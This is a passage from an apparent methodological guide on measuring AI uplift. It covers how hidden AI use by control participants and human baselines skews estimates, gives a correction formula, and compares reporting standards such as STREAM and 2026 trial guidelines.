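| Range allowed by weaker assumptions | 0.24–0.38 | 0.12–1.36 |

At one month, the estimates from all the methods show that the extra step helped. At six months, the instrumental-variable estimate shows the largest benefit, but its interval runs from a 97% reduction in risk to nearly a fourfold increase, partly because only 11 holes were still open. Even so, a team shouldn't expect statistics to make up for nearly half of the control arm using AI. Cook and colleagues found the ranges in the last row more informative, but these leave out random variation, so their narrowness is partly misleading.

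In the laboratory virus trial, the choice of whom to include in the analysis changed whether a result was statistically significant. Among everyone assigned, 68.8% of the treatment arm and 55.3% of the control arm grew cells successfully (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). The ratio of success rates hardly changed, from 1.25 to 1.28, but the p-value fell below the usual 0.05 threshold. Hong and colleagues reported both analyses and used the one with everyone assigned as the default.

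Those two p-values would be weaker evidence under the 2026 guidelines, which recommend a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects. The guidelines also recommend intention-to-treat as the primary analysis, with the effect among compliers as a check. A trial of mobile savings accounts for maternal health care in Madagascar likewise used intention-to-treat as its primary analysis. *The Impact of a Mobile Money–Based Intervention on Maternal and Neonatal Health* describes its contamination-adjusted analysis as secondary, and notes that this analysis assumes people who didn't sign up would have behaved like those who did.

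This order makes sense for uplift studies too, because the primary analysis depends on the fewest assumptions. But a safety decision shouldn't rest on that analysis alone. For example, stronger safeguards might apply from an uplift of 28 points, while the estimate is 27 points when participants are analysed as assigned and 30 after correction. It would be reckless to conclude that the model is below the threshold, because hidden AI use most likely lowered the first estimate.

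### Correcting a human baseline

A human baseline has no second arm, so the team needs an outside estimate of how well participants do with AI. It can get one by having some pilot participants use AI on the same tasks. If a share b of participants used AI, then

unaided score = (measured score − b × score with AI) / (1 − b)

Suppose the experts average 62.5%, people like them score 85% with AI, and an estimated 10% of the experts used it. The corrected baseline is (62.5 − 8.5) / 0.9, or 60%. If the share who used AI could be anywhere from 1% to 19%, the baseline lies between about 57% and 62%. A model that scores 65% beats the experts throughout that range, although the team still has to allow for random variation in both scores.

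The same formula works for average completion times, but it is risky for a single task with two or three attempts. Even if the estimated rate of AI use is 10%, one of those few people may have used AI for everything. For such tasks, it's better to repeat the doubtful attempt under supervision or show the result with and without that attempt.

### What to report

One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that it is often very difficult to tell from developers' published reports what an uplift study involved, including whether participants had a day or a week. Information about hidden AI use is probably even harder to find. The *HumanVQA* audit recorded 14 details about each test report, from recruitment to screen size, but had no separate entry for whether participants could use AI. In mental health research, *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination*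 found that trials seldom report contamination, and almost certainly report it less often than they report people failing to take up the treatment.

Two documents offer a starting point for deciding what to report. STREAM is mainly a standard for tests of AI models, including any human baselines, but an appendix gives provisional advice on uplift studies. The 2026 guidelines cover randomised trials. The table compares a suggested reporting list with the recommendations in each document.

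| Item | What to report | STREAM | 2026 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rule | Its exact wording, including search summaries and code completion | Resources available to participants | A clearly specified and justified control condition |
| Safeguards | Devices, blocking, supervision, logging and pay | Incentives, and measures against contamination | Objective tracking of AI use |
| Error rates | Number and type of planted cases, sensitivity and specificity with intervals | No specific item | No specific item for detecting AI use |
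| Flags | Number by method and arm, with admissions and missing records | Problems with compliance | Compliance in each arm |
| Exclusions | Number, reasons, and when the team wrote the rules | No specific item | Rules registered in advance, blind review, numbers and reasons |
| Sensitivity analysis | Results as assigned, with exclusions, and corrected over a range of rates | How contamination may have affected the results | Results with and without exclusions, and the effect among compliers |

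Neither document seems to discuss how accurate the detection method was. That is a serious gap, because finding no AI use means little if the method would have missed most of it.

Medicine has long required researchers to report exclusions. The 2010 CONSORT checklist for clinical trials, reproduced in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025), includes losses and exclusions after randomisation in each group, with reasons. Where no such standard applies, researchers can easily leave exclusions unreported. *Outlier Removal and the Relation with Reporting Errors and Quality of Psychological Research* (Bakker and Wicherts, 2014) examined articles that didn't report removing any data. In 41% of them, the statistics didn't match the stated sample size, which suggests that many had unreported exclusions or missing data.

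A standard also doesn't guarantee good reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) graded three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM and found seven criteria that none of them met. On the same virology test, the report on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave confidence intervals but no human baseline, while those on Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 gave a human baseline but no confidence intervals.

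Some teams may worry that describing their checks will help future participants evade them. If information is too sensitive to publish, STREAM recommends giving it to an independent third party and including a statement from that party in the report. A team could do the same with its detection rules and still publish the error rates.

Most of the list fits into a short paragraph. For the running example, it might read:

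> Control participants could not use any tool that generates answers, text or code with a language model. They worked on study laptops that blocked such tools, and we logged typing and pasting. Our checks flagged 19 of 200 control participants, and no records were missing. The same checks detected 30 of 50 planted AI-assisted cases and wrongly flagged 8 of 200 unassisted ones. We estimate that 10% of the control arm used AI (95% confidence interval 1% to 19%). The uplift was 27 points when we analyzed everyone as assigned (18 to 36), 29 points when we excluded the flagged participants, and 30 points when we corrected for estimated AI use (20 to 40). We registered the exclusion rules and all three analyses before collecting data.
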